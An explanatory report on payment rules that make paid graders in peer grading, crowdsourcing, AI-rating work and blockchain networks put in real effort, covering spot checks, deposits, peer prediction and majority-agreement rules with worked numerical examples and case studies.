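# Paying Graders for Honest Effort in Decentralised Evaluation

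## Why a paid grader may skip the work

Decentralised evaluation splits a large volume of judging among many independent graders instead of giving it to one expert authority. Universities use it when students grade one another's homework. Websites use it to label images and find abusive posts, AI companies use it to rate chatbot answers, and some blockchain networks use it to check new entries in their records. The buyer is the party that sets the payment rule and needs accurate grades, even if that party is a computer protocol. A grader is any person, company or program paid to judge, and a submission is one item to grade. The buyer receives the grades but usually cannot tell whether anyone read the submissions, and checking every grade would mean doing the whole job again.

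Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, cite an estimate that Meta spent more than $25 million on human preference judgements to align one language model, Llama 2. They add that without proper incentives, labellers may not make the effort to tell a truthful answer from one that merely sounds authoritative.

### The effort condition

A buyer with 10,000 submissions might offer graders a flat fee of $3 for each one. Grading a submission carefully costs a grader $2 in time and attention, and grading it carelessly costs nothing. A careful grader therefore keeps $1 per submission and a careless one keeps all $3, so the buyer spends $30,000 without giving graders a reason to read the submissions. A higher fee does not help, because graders receive it either way. At $10, a careful grader keeps $8 and a careless one keeps $10, so the difference is still $2.

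Economists call this problem moral hazard, or hidden action. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out the standard model. An agent chooses among actions with different costs. The principal (here the buyer) sees only an outcome, which the action makes more or less likely, and a contract attaches a payment to each outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected payment minus cost. For a grader with two options, this gives the effort condition, which any payment rule has to meet if it is to buy careful work:

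*expected pay when careful − expected pay when careless ≥ cost of care*

In the example, the right-hand side is $2, and the left-hand side is zero under a flat fee. If the two sides are equal, the grader is indifferent. The usual assumption is that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants, since a tiny extra payment would make the agent prefer to do so.

Real graders can also skim, so they have more than two options. The inequality then has to hold against every action that takes less effort, each with its own saving. In a worked example from Dütting and colleagues, three actions cost 0, 1 and 2, and one contract gives them expected payments of 0, 2 and about 2.67. After costs, the agent nets 0, 1 and about 0.67, so it chooses the middle action, even though the most expensive one beats doing nothing. Similarly, a payment rule that deters pure guessing can leave skimming as the grader's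 best choice.

Hermalin and Katz showed in 1991 that no contract can induce an action if some mix of other actions takes less effort and produces the same distribution of outcomes. Suppose half of the 10,000 submissions are good. A grader who tosses a coin for each will return roughly the same mix of "good" and "bad" as one who reads them all. If the buyer sees only that mix, no payment rule can reward reading more than coin-tossing. The buyer needs something to compare the grades with, and most of the design problem is finding it.

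### Penalties, deposits and tokens

Suppose, unrealistically, that the buyer later learns the right grade for every submission, and that a careful grader is right 90% of the time and a careless one 50%. The buyer pays a sum *B* for each correct grade and nothing for a wrong one. The effort condition becomes 0.9*B* − 0.5*B* ≥ $2, so *B* must be at least $5. At *B* = $5, a careful grader earns an average of $4.50 per submission for $2 of work, and the buyer pays about $45,000 for all 10,000 submissions.

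If the buyer can also fine graders, it can pay $2.50 for a correct grade and charge $2.50 for a wrong one. Careful work then earns $2 on average and careless work earns nothing. The gap is still $2, but the buyer's bill falls to $20,000.

People rarely accept jobs on which they can lose money, so payments usually can't fall below zero. This constraint, called limited liability, costs the buyer $25,000 in this example, and it matters even more when the buyer can check only a few grades. Xu and colleagues note that harsh enough punishment would motivate effort with very few checks, but that most real applications require payments that are not negative.

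A deposit solves part of this problem. If the grader hands over $2.50 per submission in advance, the buyer can collect the fine by keeping it. Some blockchain networks rely on this arrangement. *Blockchain Networks* (Lesavre, Varin and Yaga, 2021), an overview for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a blockchain as a digital ledger of signed transactions. The ledger groups them into linked blocks, and many computers hold copies, which makes old entries hard to alter. A payment token is a transferable digital unit, usually on such a ledger, that serves as money. A smart contract is a program that the network's computers run, recording the results on the ledger, so it can hold deposits and pay people without a middleman. The tokens that a grader deposits and can lose are called the stake, and taking them is called slashing.

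For example, Ethereum, a large blockchain network, uses graders called validators. They deposit the network's payment token, ether, and earn more of it by checking new blocks and voting for the valid ones. According to Ethereum's documentation page *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, validators earn rewards for votes that match the majority. A validator that misses its main votes loses as much as those votes would have earned.

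Slashing is a separate, harsher penalty for only three offences: proposing two different blocks for the same slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that "surrounds" another, which in effect changes history. A validator with 32 ether at stake immediately loses about 0.008 ether. Its stake then drains slowly over a 36-day removal period. A further penalty halfway through this period grows with the amount of stake slashed around the same time and can reach the entire deposit.

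All three offences are contradictions between a validator's own messages, so the messages prove the offence. A careless grade leaves no such proof. A smart contract can take a lazy grader's stake once someone shows that the grade was poor, but showing this requires either a trusted grade (one from somebody whose honesty is not in doubt) or the reports of other graders. A buyer who doesn't use a blockchain needs the same information to identify a poor grade.

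The word "token" has a second, unrelated meaning. A text token is a unit of text that a language model reads or writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, per text token, so a 1,500-word submission is around 2,000 text tokens. Model providers commonly charge by the text token. OpenAI also bills for "reasoning" tokens, which the model generates before its answer and which don't appear in the answer text.

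For a grader that runs on a language model, text tokens are part of the cost of grading carefully, and payment tokens may be the reward. An operator who feeds the model only the first page of each submission spends less on text tokens and may still collect the payment tokens. The usual pricing of AI work doesn't help the buyer either. Dütting and colleagues observe that providers usually charge per text token or by subscription, and contrast both with payment for performance.

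### Effort and honesty

The buyer wants a grader to make an effort and to report honestly what they find. Much of the earlier research on paying for opinions dealt only with honesty, on the assumption that people already had an opinion. Someone who has bought a product, for example, knows what they think of it and needs only a reason to say so truthfully. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that a grader, by contrast, forms a judgement only by doing the work.

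In the model, each submission is either good or bad. A grader who makes no effort is right half the time, and one who makes full effort reaches their own maximum accuracy. A strategy specifies how much effort to make and how to turn the resulting impression into a report. A grader who makes no effort can still report their impression truthfully, but that report is no more accurate than a coin toss and has no value to the buyer. A payment rule that rewards honesty alone is therefore not enough.

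A grader may also do the work and then misreport the result. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) quotes a contractor who had worked on training models for various AI companies and admitted to either choosing at random without paying attention or picking the worst output on purpose. Choosing at random saves effort, but finding the worst output generally takes some. The motive was sabotage, and a bonus large enough to make reading the outputs worthwhile might not deter someone who wants the grades to be wrong.

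The simplest way for a grader to skip the work is to give every item the same grade. For example, a worker screening images for objectionable content might declare them all clean without looking. Guessing takes as little effort but produces a more natural-looking spread of grades.

Skimming takes slightly more effort. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes a student who glances at an essay and notes its length, formatting and number of grammatical mistakes. These features, or cheap signals, may have nothing to do with quality, but everyone who glances sees the same ones, so skimmers can agree with each other. A grader can also copy someone else's grade, which takes only a lookup on networks that publish grades.

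Finally, the grader can hand the work to someone or something cheaper. Cox found that contractors hired to help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do it. The projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. According to another, reviewers must not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look instead for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast completion. The evidence, from internal documents and interviews with a few anonymous contractors, shows that the practice exists and that employers dismiss people for it, but not how common it is. This form of shirking is also harder to define than the others, because a model's grade might be accurate, but the buyer still loses if it was paying for human judgement in particular, as it was here.

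### When one grader's pay depends on another's

So far each grader has dealt with the buyer alone. But many payment rules use peer prediction, which scores a grader's report against other graders' reports, without any trusted grade. Under these rules, a grader's best choice depends on what the others do.

Suppose two graders judge the same submissions, half of which are good. Each is right 90% of the time after reading, with independent errors, and the buyer pays each of them $10 whenever their grades match. If both read, they match when both are right (81%) or both wrong (1%), so each earns $8.20 on average and keeps $6.20 after the cost of care. The other cases work out in the same way:

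| What one grader does | Keeps, if the other reads | Keeps, if the other always reports "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | $6.20 | $3.00 |
| Always reports "good" | $5.00 | $10.00 |

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no grader gains by changing only their own strategy. Here it is an equilibrium for both graders to read, since a grader who stops reading sees their payoff drop from $6.20 to $5.00. It is also an equilibrium for both to always report "good", since a grader who starts reading drops from $10.00 to $3.00. This second equilibrium is uninformative, meaning that the reports don't depend on quality.

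It also Pareto-dominates the first, meaning it is better for some graders and worse for none. In this case it is better for both. The comparison leaves out the buyer, who now pays $20 per submission for uninformative reports of "good". Uninformative equilibria are unavoidable under peer prediction, as Gao and colleagues explain, because a grader gains nothing by making their report depend on the quality of the work if nobody else's report does.

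A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the other graders do. Reading is not dominant in the table, because it is the better choice only if the other grader also reads. Suppose the buyer instead pays $6 for each grade that matches the right answer. Reading then nets $5.40 − $2 = $3.40 and guessing nets $3.00 whatever the other grader does, so reading is dominant. This is much safer for the buyer, because graders can see that reading earns them more without having to predict what their colleagues will do. However, the buyer has to know the right answer to use this scheme.

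An equilibrium in which graders read can also break down if enough of them stop. If the $10 rule still applies but each grader is matched with a random member of a large group in which a share *x* always reports "good", reading nets 6.20 − 3.20*x* dollars and always reporting "good" nets 5.00 + 5.00*x*. The two are equal when *x* is about 0.15. Above that share, the remaining graders do better by also reporting "good" without reading.

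### The CrowdGrader record

*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) analyses a US university course that used CrowdGrader, an online peer-grading tool. The course had 83 students and 27 homework assignments, and each student graded five submissions per assignment. The early homework was fairly easy, so a large share of submissions deserved the top mark. As the course went on, more and more students gave the top mark to everything they graded. By the 13th assignment about 60% were doing so, and submissions with obvious flaws were getting high grades.

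Saving time was one reason to join in. The other was the review grade, the classroom equivalent of a payment rule. In peer grading of this sort, the review grade is part of a student's own mark and depends on how close their grades come to the consensus. In the simplest version that de Alfaro and colleagues describe, the penalty is the squared distance from the average grade. Suppose five students grade a flawed submission that deserves 6 out of 10. Four give it 10 without reading it, and the fifth reads it and gives it 6. The average is 9.2, so the careful student's penalty is 10.24 and each of the others gets 0.64. If the fifth student had also given it 10, nobody would have had a penalty. Diligent graders in the class did get low review grades for accurate work, and initially honest students who saw this happening joined in.

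The 60% figure counts every student who gave five top marks, including any whose five submissions deserved them. The class was also unusually bad. Across 93 assignments in classes of at least 50 students, including this one, the share was 24.3% before the tool began to count instructors' own grades. Students also had a reason to favour top marks that most paid graders lack, since they were being graded too. Even without that reason, the diligent minority comes under pressure wherever pay follows the consensus and enough of the other graders have stopped reading.

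Between the 13th and 14th assignments, the instructor announced a new procedure that would penalise indiscriminate top marks, and the share of students giving them fell sharply. But the hastily designed procedure did not work, and the students went back to inflating grades and reading very little.

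## Checking a random sample against trusted grades

A buyer who can't afford to check every grade can still check a few. In a spot check, the buyer picks a submission at random, gets a trusted grade for it and pays the grader according to how closely their grade matches the trusted one. Graders don't know in advance which submissions the buyer will pick, so being careless with any of them risks lower pay. Whether that risk is enough to deter carelessness depends on how often the buyer checks and how much money is at stake in each check.

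### The minimum check rate

Gao and colleagues analyse the simplest version of this rule. With probability *p*, the buyer checks a report and pays a reward that depends on the match. Otherwise the buyer pays a fixed sum, whatever the report was. Careful and careless graders get the same fixed sum, so it cancels out of the effort condition. The lowest check rate that makes care worthwhile is then

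*minimum p = cost of care ÷ (average checked reward when careful − average checked reward when careless)*

Suppose care costs a grader $2 per submission, as before, and the buyer pays $50 when a checked report matches the trusted grade and nothing otherwise. Careful graders match the trusted grade 80% of the time and careless ones 50%, so a check is worth $40 on average to a careful grader and $25 to a careless one. For the extra $15 per check to cover the $2 cost of care, the buyer has to check at least 2 ÷ 15, or 13.3%, of reports. For 10,000 submissions, that takes about 1,330 trusted grades.

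The formula does not include other graders' reports because each report is compared with the trusted grade. Grading carefully is therefore a dominant strategy at any checking rate above the 13.3% minimum. At exactly 13.3%, graders are indifferent between grading carefully and not.

In the formula, "careless" has to mean the most profitable way of avoiding work, which may be skimming rather than guessing. If a grader can skim at a cost of $0.50 and match the trusted grade 70% of the time, reading properly costs $1.50 more and raises the expected value of a check to the grader by only $5. The minimum checking rate is then $1.50/$5, or 30%.

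Doubling the prize to $100 halves the minimum rate to 6.7%, so the buyer needs half as many trusted grades but pays graders the same amount. A careful grader earns an average of 0.133 × 0.8 × $50 = $5.33 per submission under the first prize and 0.067 × 0.8 × $100 = $5.33 under the second. Average pay at the minimum rate is always the cost of care times 0.8 ÷ (0.8 − 0.5), whatever the prize. Gao and colleagues leave this expense out of their analysis because they have in mind marks, points and badges, which cost the buyer nothing, but a buyer who pays in money has to include it.

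A deposit lowers the bill. Suppose the buyer pays a flat $3.33 per submission and takes $50 from the grader's deposit whenever a checked report doesn't match. A careful grader loses $1.33 on average and a careless one $3.33, so the gap is still $2:

| Payment rule | Minimum check rate | Average payment to a careful grader |
|---|---|---|
| $50 for a checked match | 13.3% | $5.33 |
| $100 for a checked match | 6.7% | $5.33 |
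| $3.33 flat, $50 of deposit lost on a checked mismatch | 13.3% | $2.00 |
| $3.33 flat, $100 of deposit lost on a checked mismatch | 6.7% | $2.00 |

The saving makes careful graders' pay riskier. Over 100 submissions at the 13.3% rate, a careful grader earns $333 in fees and, on average, loses $50 between two and three times through honest disagreement with the trusted grader. People who dislike that risk will ask for a higher fee, and people without savings can't take the job. Very large prizes have a similar drawback because they make pay depend heavily on luck. Pooling many checks into one bonus reduces the role of luck, as a later section explains.

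### One instructor and a whole class

De Alfaro and colleagues designed a spot-checking rule for CrowdGrader after the grade inflation described above. In their flat scheme, the instructor grades a random subset of submissions. A student who has graded one of these gets a penalty proportional to the squared difference between their grade and the instructor's. Any other student gets a penalty based on the squared difference between their grade and the average of the other graders' grades.

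Suppose that everyone gives a grade of *D* to a submission that deserves *q*, without reading it, and that one student considers reading it. That student's best grade is a compromise, (1 − *p*)*D* + *pq*, because the comparison will be with the instructor only with probability *p* and otherwise with classmates who gave *D*. The compromise lowers the expected penalty by *αp*²(*D* − *q*)², where *α* is the weight of the penalty in the student's mark. Reading is worthwhile if this reduction exceeds its cost, *C*. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that if

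*p > √(C ÷ ασ²)*

then in every equilibrium the typical error in a student's grades is smaller than *σ*.

Above this bound, a consensus on top marks breaks down. If students repeatedly adjust to one another's last grades, each round multiplies the error by 1 − *p*. With *p* at 0.5, the grade for a submission that deserves 6 falls from 10 to 8, then 7, then 6.5.

The bound has a square root because unchecked students are compared with their classmates. If they received a flat mark instead, the bound would be *C* ÷ *ασ*², and a required checking rate of 0.5 would fall to 0.25. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that adding peer prediction can increase the number of checks a buyer needs.

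De Alfaro and colleagues give the example of a class where the review grade counts for a quarter of the mark and the student's own submission for the rest. Spending an hour on grading classmates instead of homework lowers the student's submission grade by one point out of ten. If a review takes five minutes, keeping errors below one point requires *p* to be at least 0.5. Each student reviews five submissions, so in a class of 100 the instructor can reach that value by grading 13 submissions.

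The figure of 13 looks optimistic because it weighs the time saved by skipping one five-minute review against the chance that any of the student's five reviews is checked. A student who skips all five saves 25 minutes, and the formula then gives a bound above 1, which the instructor can't meet even by grading everything. The scheme does better against gross inflation. If a student gives 10 to work that deserves 6, the bound is about 0.28 even when all 25 minutes are counted.

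Whatever the right share is, the number of assignments the instructor has to grade grows in proportion to the class. At the example's rate, 1,000 students would need about 130 instructor grades per assignment and 10,000 students about 1,300. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore recommend the flat scheme only for classes of up to a few hundred. A company may find this less of a problem than a single instructor with limited time, because it can increase its budget for trusted grades as the volume of work grows.

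### A tree of graders

The tree scheme is meant to keep the instructor's work constant. The instructor is at the top, with a few students on the level below. Each of these has a few students below them, and so on down to the submissions. Everyone, at every level, grades submissions. Each student shares one submission with the person directly above, and the penalty is the squared difference between their two grades. Students don't know which submission they share.

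The proof that everyone grades accurately starts with the instructor, whose grades are assumed to be accurate. A first-level student will be compared with one of the instructor's grades but doesn't know which, and so does best by grading every submission accurately. Second-level students can work this out, so they expect accurate grades from the person above them and face the same choice. The argument repeats at every level, which makes accurate grading the only equilibrium.

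That version of the proof assumes that reading is free. If reading has a cost, the penalty for a careless grade must exceed *K* times that cost, where *K* is the number of graders below each person, because the grader above sees only about one submission in *K*. For example, if reading costs $2 and *K* is 5, the penalty must be more than $10. The same penalty works for a class of any size, and the instructor still checks only the few students on the first level.

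The argument holds only if every student is rational and expects everyone above them to be rational too. Careful grading is an equilibrium, but it isn't a dominant strategy. If a first-level student gives a submission 10 without reading it, an honest student below who gives it 6 gets a penalty of 16, and anyone who expects this has a reason to guess high. De Alfaro and colleagues accept that the scheme is unfair to such honest students. They argue that it is still more acceptable than a rule under which a student's mark depends on the whole class, since only the few people directly above can cause the unfair penalty. Gao and colleagues add that students need to know which level they are on, so the scheme treats them differently from the start.

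Goel and Faltings (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, also need only a few trusted grades. They give tasks with known answers to a few workers and estimate everyone else's accuracy from that of their peers. Their guarantee is stronger, a form of dominant strategy, but Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2020) point out in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* that it holds only if workers treat all their tasks in the same way.

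De Alfaro and colleagues' published classroom figures are for the flat scheme. In 31 assignments (3,781 submissions) where instructors or teaching assistants also graded, 11.3% of students gave top marks to everything they reviewed, down from 24.3% earlier. When instructors checked submissions with top marks, their grades were within 5% of the students' grade in 62.7% of cases and within 10% in 73.3%. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that collusion on unjustified top marks "effectively ceased".

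The fall is large, but that conclusion is too strong. More than a quarter of the top marks that instructors reviewed still differed from the instructor's grade by more than 10%. Instructors also chose whether to use the option, so the later classes may have differed in other ways. The earlier group also included the unusually bad class.

### Checking some reports more than others

Gao and colleagues suggested that a buyer might need fewer trusted grades if the chance of checking a report depended on the report itself. Zarkoob and colleagues found that when there are only two possible grades, the best rule is to check the rarer grade more often, whether or not it looks suspicious. They had started from the natural guess that the buyer should check suspicious reports more often, such as a set of very high marks on a very difficult assignment.

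The reason is that graders in their model earn money only when the buyer checks them. A check is a chance to win a prize, and a lazy grader's best bet is the common grade, which will probably match. Checking the common grade less often makes that bet worth less. If "good" is the common grade, the optimal rates are

*rate for "good" = (cost of care ÷ prize) ÷ (P(bad | bad) − P(bad))*

*rate for "bad" = (cost of care ÷ prize) ÷ (P(good | good) − P(good))*

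P(bad) is the chance that a careful reader finds a submission bad, and P(bad | bad) is that chance given that another careful reader has found it bad.

In one example, 80% of submissions are good, anyone who reads a submission grades it correctly 90% of the time, and the prize is 25 times the cost of grading carefully, say $50 and $2. A grader who always reports "good" matches the trusted grade 74% of the time, and a careful grader matches it 82% of the time. A check therefore earns the careful grader only $4 more on average, so a buyer who checks all reports at the same rate has to check half of them to cover the $2 cost. Under the optimal rule, the buyer checks about 10% of "good" reports and 29% of "bad" ones. With three graders per submission, the trusted grader has to read 18% of submissions instead of 50%. A careful grader's average pay also falls from $20.50 per submission to about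 $5.76.

The buyer has to leave some trusted grades partly unused to get the full saving. When a "bad" report triggers a check, the buyer could compare the other graders' reports with the same trusted grade at no extra cost. But if the buyer did this every time, they would pay out more often on "good" reports and need more checks overall to restore the incentive.

If the buyer pays a flat fee and takes $50 from a deposit for each mismatch found by a check, a check can only lose the grader money. The same calculation then gives the opposite result, with checking rates of 29% for "good" reports and 10% for "bad" ones. Checking the lazy grader's favourite report more often is therefore the right policy with fines but not with prizes.

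The advantage over a single rate disappears when the two grades are equally common, and it shrinks when more people grade each submission. With ten graders in the example, the trusted grader's share rises to 23%. The buyer also has to know beforehand how common good submissions are and how accurate graders are. Zarkoob and colleagues did not extend the proof beyond two grades.

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) applies the idea to people who report their own competence and may be tempted to overstate it. In one of its mechanisms, the buyer audits only reports that reach a set threshold and gives all lower reports the same grade. People do at least as well by reporting honestly as by lying, and the buyer never punishes anyone who tells the truth.

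### Estimating effort from grading records

A buyer with a record of past grades can look for graders who seem not to be reading the work. *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* (Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical model for this. The unknowns are each submission's true grade and each grader's reliability, probability of making an effort, and bias towards generous or harsh grades. When graders make an effort, their grades scatter around the true grade plus their bias. When they don't, their grades usually fall near the class average, which is the safest guess for someone who hasn't read the work, and occasionally anywhere on the scale. A computer repeatedly re-estimates each unknown from the current values of the others, and the results show how likely each explanation of the record is.

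The team fitted the model to four offerings of a computer science course between 2018 and 2021. Each had about 120 students, who wrote 11 weekly essays and produced between 6,088 and 7,068 peer grades. Teaching assistants also checked between 474 and 644 essays per offering, mostly picking those with suspiciously high average grades, strong disagreement between graders, or graders with poor records.

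Nobody knew which students had made an effort, so the team tested how well the model predicted held-back grades. Including effort improved the predictions significantly in only one of the four offerings. In the two where it made the least difference, the staff had tried harder to catch careless graders, so there may have been less carelessness to find. That explanation is plausible, but the model may instead be poor at detecting carelessness, and the data can't show which is true.

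Simulated classes allow a more direct test because each student's true effort is known. After one week of grading, the model's ranking of students by effort had a correlation of only 0.3 with the true ranking, rising to about 0.7 with more weeks of data. Reliability was much easier to estimate, with a correlation of 0.6 after one week and 0.9 after eight. The effort estimates got much worse when the model's assumptions about careless grading were wrong.

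Effort is hard to detect because a lazy grader who reports the class average looks much like a diligent one who happened to get average essays. A correlation of 0.3 is far too weak to justify docking anyone's pay, although it may help the buyer decide whom to check next. Zarkoob and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in their own course by giving each student the best peer-grading mark the data could justify, and by giving extra grading practice to those who might be unreliable.

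### Spot checks in use

The same research group built spot checks into a peer-grading tool. In *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021), a teaching assistant regrades each checked submission and scores the students' reviews of it out of ten. The second score matters because the reasons for a grade are harder to guess than the grade itself.

Students start in a supervised pool, where a teaching assistant grades everything and only the assistant's grades count. By default, they move to an independent pool once they score at least 35 out of 50 on their five latest reviews, and a bad result in a later check can send them back. In one course with 117 students, teaching assistants wrote 460 reviews for 1,203 submissions, which is a lot of trusted labour. About 40% of students had qualified for the independent pool by the first assignment and about 80% by the second, and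 the share then stayed near 80%. The designers credit the system with motivating most students to review well, but they had no comparison class.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat on private, professional auditors who measure factories' pollution for the state regulator. Factories chose and paid their own auditors. Audits often sold for less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them.

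The researchers randomly assigned half of 473 factories to a new system. Each of these factories got a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings. Everyone knew this rate, but the visits were unannounced. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy in these checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false passes by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The factories also cut their emissions.

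This randomised test used real money, but it made several changes at once, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of the effect came from the 20% checks and how much from no longer having factories pay their own auditors. They do have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy improved reporting further.

### Where checking breaks down

Every scheme so far relies on careful graders' reports being closer to the trusted grade than careless graders' reports are. Honest mistakes reduce this difference. In the first example, careful graders who are right 90% of the time match the trusted grader 80% of the time if the trusted grader is right 87.5% of the time and makes independent errors. The buyer would need to check 10% of reports and pay $4.50 per submission if the trusted grader were perfect, but check 50% and pay $14.50 if the trusted grader were right only 60% of the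 time.

If a trusted grader skims, graders who skim in the same way will match the trusted grades better than those who read. Trusted graders can also have a motive to mislead. The auditors who checked factory pollution in Gujarat were supposed to be the regulator's trusted source, and the court that set up the system had threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licence. Duflo and colleagues report in their summary of the study that auditors under the old system found 7% of factories over the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. A buyer who had used those audits to check other graders would have punished the honest ones.

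Checks also fail if graders can recognise them. Companies often mix questions with known answers into ordinary work, because each trusted grade can then be used to check many graders. But the stock of such questions is limited, and *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) shows that colluding workers can exploit this limit. Graders who know which questions are checks can read only those.

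Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied this problem for people who choose the better of two chatbot answers. They argue that a good check question has a nearly certain answer and looks like any other question. To find candidates, they used a reward model, a program trained to predict which answer people prefer, and took the pairs for which its predictions were most confident. On most of the datasets they tried, people's choices matched the model's predictions for over 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth.

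A test with 90 online workers then compared these hidden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Workers who got every hidden question right were more accurate on the rest of the task than those who missed any, and the gap was larger than with the obvious checks, so the hidden questions were better at identifying careful workers. The test doesn't show that paying workers based on these questions makes them more careful. Questions with near-certain answers may also be easy, in which case they catch workers who don't read at all but miss those who skim.

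Incentives are harder to maintain when graders can copy an AI system's answer, a newer problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider a worker who can either check an AI suggestion or submit it unchecked. Checking changes the result only when the suggestion is wrong. If 1% of suggestions are wrong and a careful worker catches every error, a $50 prize for a correct answer rewards checking by an average of $0.50. That is less than the $2 cost of care, so the incentive is too small even if every report is compared with a trusted grade. Under the minimum-rate formula, average pay has to reach $200 per submission, compared with $4 if the AI were wrong half the time.

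Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that pays a fixed amount per correct answer, including random checks, the required payment grows at least in proportion to 1 ÷ the AI's error rate. More elaborate rules based on accuracy can slow the growth, but the payment still increases without limit as the AI improves. These results assume that payments can't fall below zero. Deposits would keep the average payment down, but with a 10% check rate the worker in the example would have to put $2,000 at risk on each submission. Yin and colleagues' own solution is to plant wrong AI suggestions on purpose, which a later section covers.

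Finally, there may be no trusted grader, as on a token network whose members don't accept any one person's judgement. The network could appoint a panel to do the checking, but the panel members would also be paid graders whose effort nobody sees. The tree scheme doesn't solve this, because its proof assumes an accurate instructor at the top. For such cases, Xu and colleagues use a measure called spot check equivalence, which expresses how effective a peer prediction rule is by comparing it with spot checking.

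## Paying graders for agreeing with the majority

A buyer with no trusted grader can use peer prediction. Its simplest rule, output agreement, pays a grader for matching one randomly chosen peer, as in the earlier $10 example. Other versions pay for matching the majority or, when grades are numbers, for coming close to the median. Blockchain networks often use these rules because a smart contract can apply them using only the graders' reports.

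### Why truth might win

In *SchellingCoin*, Buterin (2014) proposed such a rule for oracles, which are services that supply smart contracts with outside facts, such as the temperature in Berlin. Users first submit their answers in sealed form and then reveal them. The contract sorts the answers and pays the same number of tokens to everyone whose answer falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

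The name refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. Buterin gives the example of two prisoners in separate rooms who go free if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Random choices would match one time in eight, but most people pick 100,000, a focal point, because it stands out and they expect the other prisoner to think so too. Buterin argues that truth is the strongest focal point because people can easily match many others by telling the truth, while settling on one particular lie is nearly impossible.

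Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, a design for a blockchain arbitration service, describes a stricter version in which the minority pays. A holder with a balance of *h* tokens gets

*+δh for voting with the majority, −δh for voting against it*

where *δ* is a fixed share. At 1%, a holder with 100 tokens worth $1 each gains or loses $1 per vote.

Schuh argues that jurors have a reason to vote honestly because a vote's expected payoff rises with its chance of winning. If jurors think their peers recognise the right answer more often than chance, their best vote is for the right answer, since it is the most likely to win. This argument covers jurors who already have an opinion but leaves out the effort of forming one.

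### What reading is worth

Suppose graders gain or lose $1 per submission in this way. Everyone reporting "good" without reading is an equilibrium, as it is under the $10 rule. Each grader then earns $1 on every submission, and no other equilibrium pays more.

Reading submissions can leave a grader worse off even when everyone else reads them. Suppose 90% of submissions are good and the majority is always right. A careful grader who is right 95% of the time earns $0.95 − $0.05 = $0.90 on average, while one who always reports "good" earns $0.90 − $0.10 = $0.80. Reading therefore earns the grader an extra $0.10 but costs $2.

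The buyer can raise the stakes, but the amount needed depends heavily on how common good work is:

| Share of submissions that are good | Careful grader matches | Lazy grader matches | Gain or loss per vote needed to cover $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 50% | $2.22 |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | $20 |
| 94% | 95% | 94% | $100 |
| Above 95% | 95% | Above 95% | No amount is enough |

In the last row, a careful grader who finds a fault is more likely to be mistaken than right. They would do better to report "good" anyway, so they have no reason to look. Higher stakes also make the uninformative equilibrium more attractive, because graders who all report "good" now collect $20 per vote instead of $1. The next section covers rules meant to address this problem by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

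Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, prove that if a juror's payment is any function of the share of jurors who voted the same way, there is an equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort. In their model, jurors start at 50% accuracy, choose how much effort to make, and then vote with or against what they find. If all the other jurors toss coins, both votes have the same expected payment, so a juror gains nothing by finding the right answer.

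They also prove that every equilibrium has a mirror image in which all jurors reverse their votes. If jurors reach the right verdict 95% of the time in one equilibrium, they reach the wrong one 95% of the time in its mirror image and are paid the same.

Their positive result is that well-chosen payments can support an equilibrium in which the majority is very likely to be right. A juror makes an effort there only if

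*f′(0) × Q > 1*

where *f′(0)* is how fast accuracy rises with the first unit of effort and *Q* is how much more the juror expects to earn by voting for the right answer. The jurors can also compare their own judgement with past verdicts, which helps them to coordinate on the right equilibrium rather than its mirror image. In the simulations, most jurors also have to be the kind whose judgement improves with effort.

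### InfiCoEvalChain

In *InfiCoEvalChain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) pay people who test language models according to how close their results are to the median. Test scores vary from run to run. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, repeated runs of the same model had an average standard deviation of 1.67 points, compared with 0.91 across the top ten models on the leaderboard. Yang and colleagues therefore want many independent operators to run each test with different hardware and settings.

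Operators deposit tokens, submit sealed scores and then reveal them. Those who took part share 100 payment tokens per task:

*weight = exp(−(score − median)² ÷ 2σ²)*

*reward = 100 × weight ÷ sum of all weights*

Here *σ* is between 1 and 1.5 times the median distance from the median. Suppose five operators report 78, 79, 80, 81 and 90. The median is 80, and if *σ* is 1, they earn about 5.8, 25.8, 42.6, 25.8 and 0 tokens. As intended, the rule gives the outlier nothing. But the operator who reported 78 earns about a seventh as much as the one who reported 80, although honest runs on HumanEval can easily differ by two points.

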